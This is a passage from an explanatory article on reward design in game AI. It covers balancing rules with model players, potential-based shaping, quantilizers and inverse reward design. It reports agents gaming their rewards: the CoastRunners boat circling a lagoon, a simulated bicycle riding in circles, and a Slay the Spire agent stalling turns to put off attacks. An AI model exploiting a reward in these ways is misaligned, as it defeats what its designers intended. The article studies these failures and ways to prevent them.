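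The researchers also tuned and tested the rules with a weaker version of the same model. The table shows how many of 100 games the Empire won under two of the resulting sets of rules.

| Players in the test | Rules tuned with two strong players | Rules tuned with a strong Empire and weak Nomads |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 51 | 29 |
| Both weak | 53 | 37 |
| Strong Empire, weak Nomads | 81 | 52 |
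| Weak Empire, strong Nomads | 24 | 6 |

The rules in the first column are still fair when the players are unequal, because the stronger player wins 81 games as the Empire and 76 as the Nomads. In the second column, the search reached an even split by handicapping the Empire, so the Nomads win 71 games out of 100 when both players are strong. An even win rate is good evidence of fair rules only if both players are equally skilled with their own side. Using the same model for both sides does not guarantee equal skill, since a model might be better at farming than at raiding.

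The rules stayed fairly balanced with other players. Under rules tuned with InternVL3.5-8B, the Empire won 50 of 100 games when Qwen3.5-9B played both sides, 51 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four of the researchers played 60 games among themselves, and the Empire won 32, but 60 games are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either side. Three of them also played 120 games against the two versions of InternVL3.5, winning 48 of 60 as the Empire and 55 of 60 as the Nomads. The rules may favour the Nomads when people play them, but the difference could be due to chance.

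A game with perfectly balanced sides could still have degenerate strategies. If the best plan for each side were to rush the enemy city with one kind of unit, each could still win half its games. *RuleSmith* reports 229 different three-turn openings in 300 games, but it does not claim that tuning made play more varied. A more direct test would use a game with several kinds of fighting unit and pit a player who may build only one kind against a player who may build anything.

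The prompts also gave the models a strategy guide, which makes them less likely to try something the guide's writer had not thought of. An opponent trained only to win, like the ones that beat KataGo, would test the rules more severely.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers often add bonuses to a sparse reward to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, such as a rough estimate of how good the position is. When the game moves from *s* to *s*′, the agent receives the extra reward

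*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a game that starts in *s*₀ and ends in *s*_T after *T* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

Σ γ^*t* · [γΦ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₜ)] = γ^*T* · Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

The potential of each state in between is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel. Every plan begins in the same starting state, so if the potential of every final state is zero, the bonuses lower every plan's total by the same amount, Φ(*s*₀), and do not change which plan is best.

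The condition on final states is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates it with a choice between two endings. In a strategy game, these might be a conquest worth 100 and a treaty worth 0. The potential could be the gold in the treasury, which starts empty and ends at 10 after the conquest or 1,000 after the treaty. Without discounting, the rewards then total 110 for the conquest and 1,000 for the treaty, so the agent signs the treaty. If the potential of both endings is zero, the agent loses its gold bonus on the last move, and the conquest again earns 100 more than the treaty.

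Ordinary bonuses are not taken back in this way, so an agent may be able to collect them repeatedly. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. Suppose each step towards the goal also earns 3 points. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point on every round trip without reaching the goal. With a potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal, a step back loses 4 points and the round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

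In a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behavior is best under the designer's original reward, even if that reward is wrong. If OpenAI had added a potential-based bonus for progress to the game's points in CoastRunners, the boat would still have done best by circling in the lagoon. Likewise, a player rewarded for its final gold would still sell the granaries.

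The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, which training may never find. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, the bonus has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each move is, so its usefulness depends on how good those estimates are. The ideal potential would be the true value of each position under best play, which the judge trained on Freeciv replays was meant to approximate. In a test on a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally more than ordinary ones, but were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them.

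### Three rewards for a card game

*Reward Shaping* (2026), a developer's account of training an agent on Slay the Spire 2, gives a practical example of these problems. In the game, the player fights monsters with a hand of cards, and the monsters attack whenever the player ends a turn. The developer tried three rewards in succession.

| Reward | Win rate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | About 5% | Almost random play |
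| Penalty for lost health, bonus for kills | 40–50% | Fights of more than 40 turns |
| Penalties for lost health and for each turn, larger reward for healthier wins | 70–85% | Fights of 4 to 8 turns |

With the second reward, the agent avoided ending its turn and played useless cards to delay the next attack. The developer's explanation is that the agent minimised the health it lost *per step* and had no penalty for taking longer. This explanation is incomplete, because training adds up rewards over a fight, and spreading the same damage over more steps doesn't improve the total. Discounting may also have encouraged the stalling. The win rate looked plausible for a while, but the growing length of the fights revealed the problem.

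The third reward subtracts twice the share of health lost, adds between 1 and 2 points for a win depending on the health left, and subtracts 1 for a loss. Each turn also costs 0.01. Ignoring that small penalty, healing and discounting, an agent that starts at full health and wins with a share *h* left earns

1 + *h* − 2(1 − *h*) = 3*h* − 1,

and one that loses earns −3. A cautious plan that always wins with 20 percent of health left earns −0.4. A riskier plan that wins nine times in ten with 80 percent left, and otherwise loses, averages 0.96. The reward therefore favours the plan that wins less often. That may suit the full game, where lost health carries over to the next fight, but it changes what the agent is trying to achieve. A potential-based bonus for health would not, because the agent would have to pay it back at the end of the fight.

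The developer changed several parts of the reward between the second and third versions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the turn penalty alone. Each version also trained for only an hour or two.

### Picking from the ordinary plans

A designer who doesn't trust the score can have the program optimise it less. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people would choose, weighted by how likely people are to choose them. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

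Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* in the ordinary distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Plans outside the top fraction have *Q*(*a*) = 0. Those inside become 1/*q* times as likely as before, because their probabilities have to add up to 1 instead of *q*. A plan on the boundary may become less likely than that, so in every case

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of a plan, meaning harm that the score leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Then

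Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of an ordinary plan. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is or how it relates to the score.

Suppose a tournament organiser has 1,000 fleets designed by people and a simulator that scores them. Two of the fleets use a loophole that would ruin the tournament, a harm counted as 100, and the others do no hidden harm. In the worst case, the two loophole fleets score highest.

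| How the program picks a fleet | Chance of a loophole fleet | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 (top 100) | 2% | 2 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 (top 10) | 20% | 20 |
| Highest score | 100% | 100 |

With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm is exactly ten times the ordinary level, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. This safety also means a weaker fleet. If the best honest fleet wins 95 percent of its battles and the top 100 average 70 percent, the organiser's expected win rate is 25 percentage points lower than if they chose the best honest fleet. A good but surprising plan that one person in 10,000 would choose, perhaps like the German fleets of Diplodocus, has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected with *q* = 0.1.

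Quantilizers offer little protection against loopholes that people already use. If 150 of the 1,000 fleets used the loophole and it was the best way to win, all of the top 100 might use it. *When to use quantilization* therefore assumes that a designer may forget some failures when writing the score, but not those they often commit.

MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the program picks from the top tenth separately on each of three turns, a harmful sequence of moves can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as in ordinary play. Picking a whole plan at the start keeps the factor at ten, but requires a distribution of whole plans, including replies to whatever the opponent does. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions over many steps and gives a reasonably fast algorithm that relies on an assumption about how the harm in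 different rounds is related.

AlphaStar's penalty for straying from human play was a similar but looser limit, though it was meant to make the program stronger. Such a penalty discourages unusual play on average, but it doesn't cap how much more likely any particular plan can become than it is in human play.

### Treating the score as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The designer wrote it with certain situations in mind, and it may be a poor guide anywhere else. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

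P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β*T*).

Here *T* is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The agent uses this to work out how probable each possible goal is. It then samples likely goals and picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward across them.

Suppose the designers of a boat race test their reward on courses without a lagoon, where hitting targets and making progress go together, so the agent can't infer which of the two they care about. If normal racing scores 100 on both measures, circling on a new course with a lagoon might score 120 for targets but only 10 for progress. A cautious agent compares the worst cases, 10 for circling and 100 for racing, so it races.

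The agent needs a common scale like this because the worst case depends on where each reward's zero is set. Average behaviour in the training environment worked best of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared.

They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map had only dirt and grass, while 5 percent of the test map was lava, which the written reward did not cover. A robot that followed the written reward exactly often drove through the lava. The cautious robot treated the value of lava as unknown, because the training map had none, and reliably went around it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors recognised.

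In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided the lava when the designer's reward was based directly on those numbers. Both the literal and the cautious robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the cautious robot did worse because the sorting made it harder to infer which goals fitted the designer's reward and where those goals disagreed.

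Inverse reward design would probably not have stopped the real CoastRunners boat from circling. OpenAI's course already had the lagoon, so an agent that assumed the reward worked well there would have inferred that its designers wanted it to circle. The method helps in situations the designer had not encountered when choosing the reward, but it can lead the agent to treat an overlooked loophole in a familiar situation as intended.

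It would also be hard to apply to a large strategy game. The agent has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, and the true goal has to be close to one of those candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only goals that are weighted sums of features, which can't express, for example, that a fifth soldier is worth less than the first. They also point out that a cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, such as a giant pot of gold that was not on the training map. They expected the agent would need to ask its designer about such cases.
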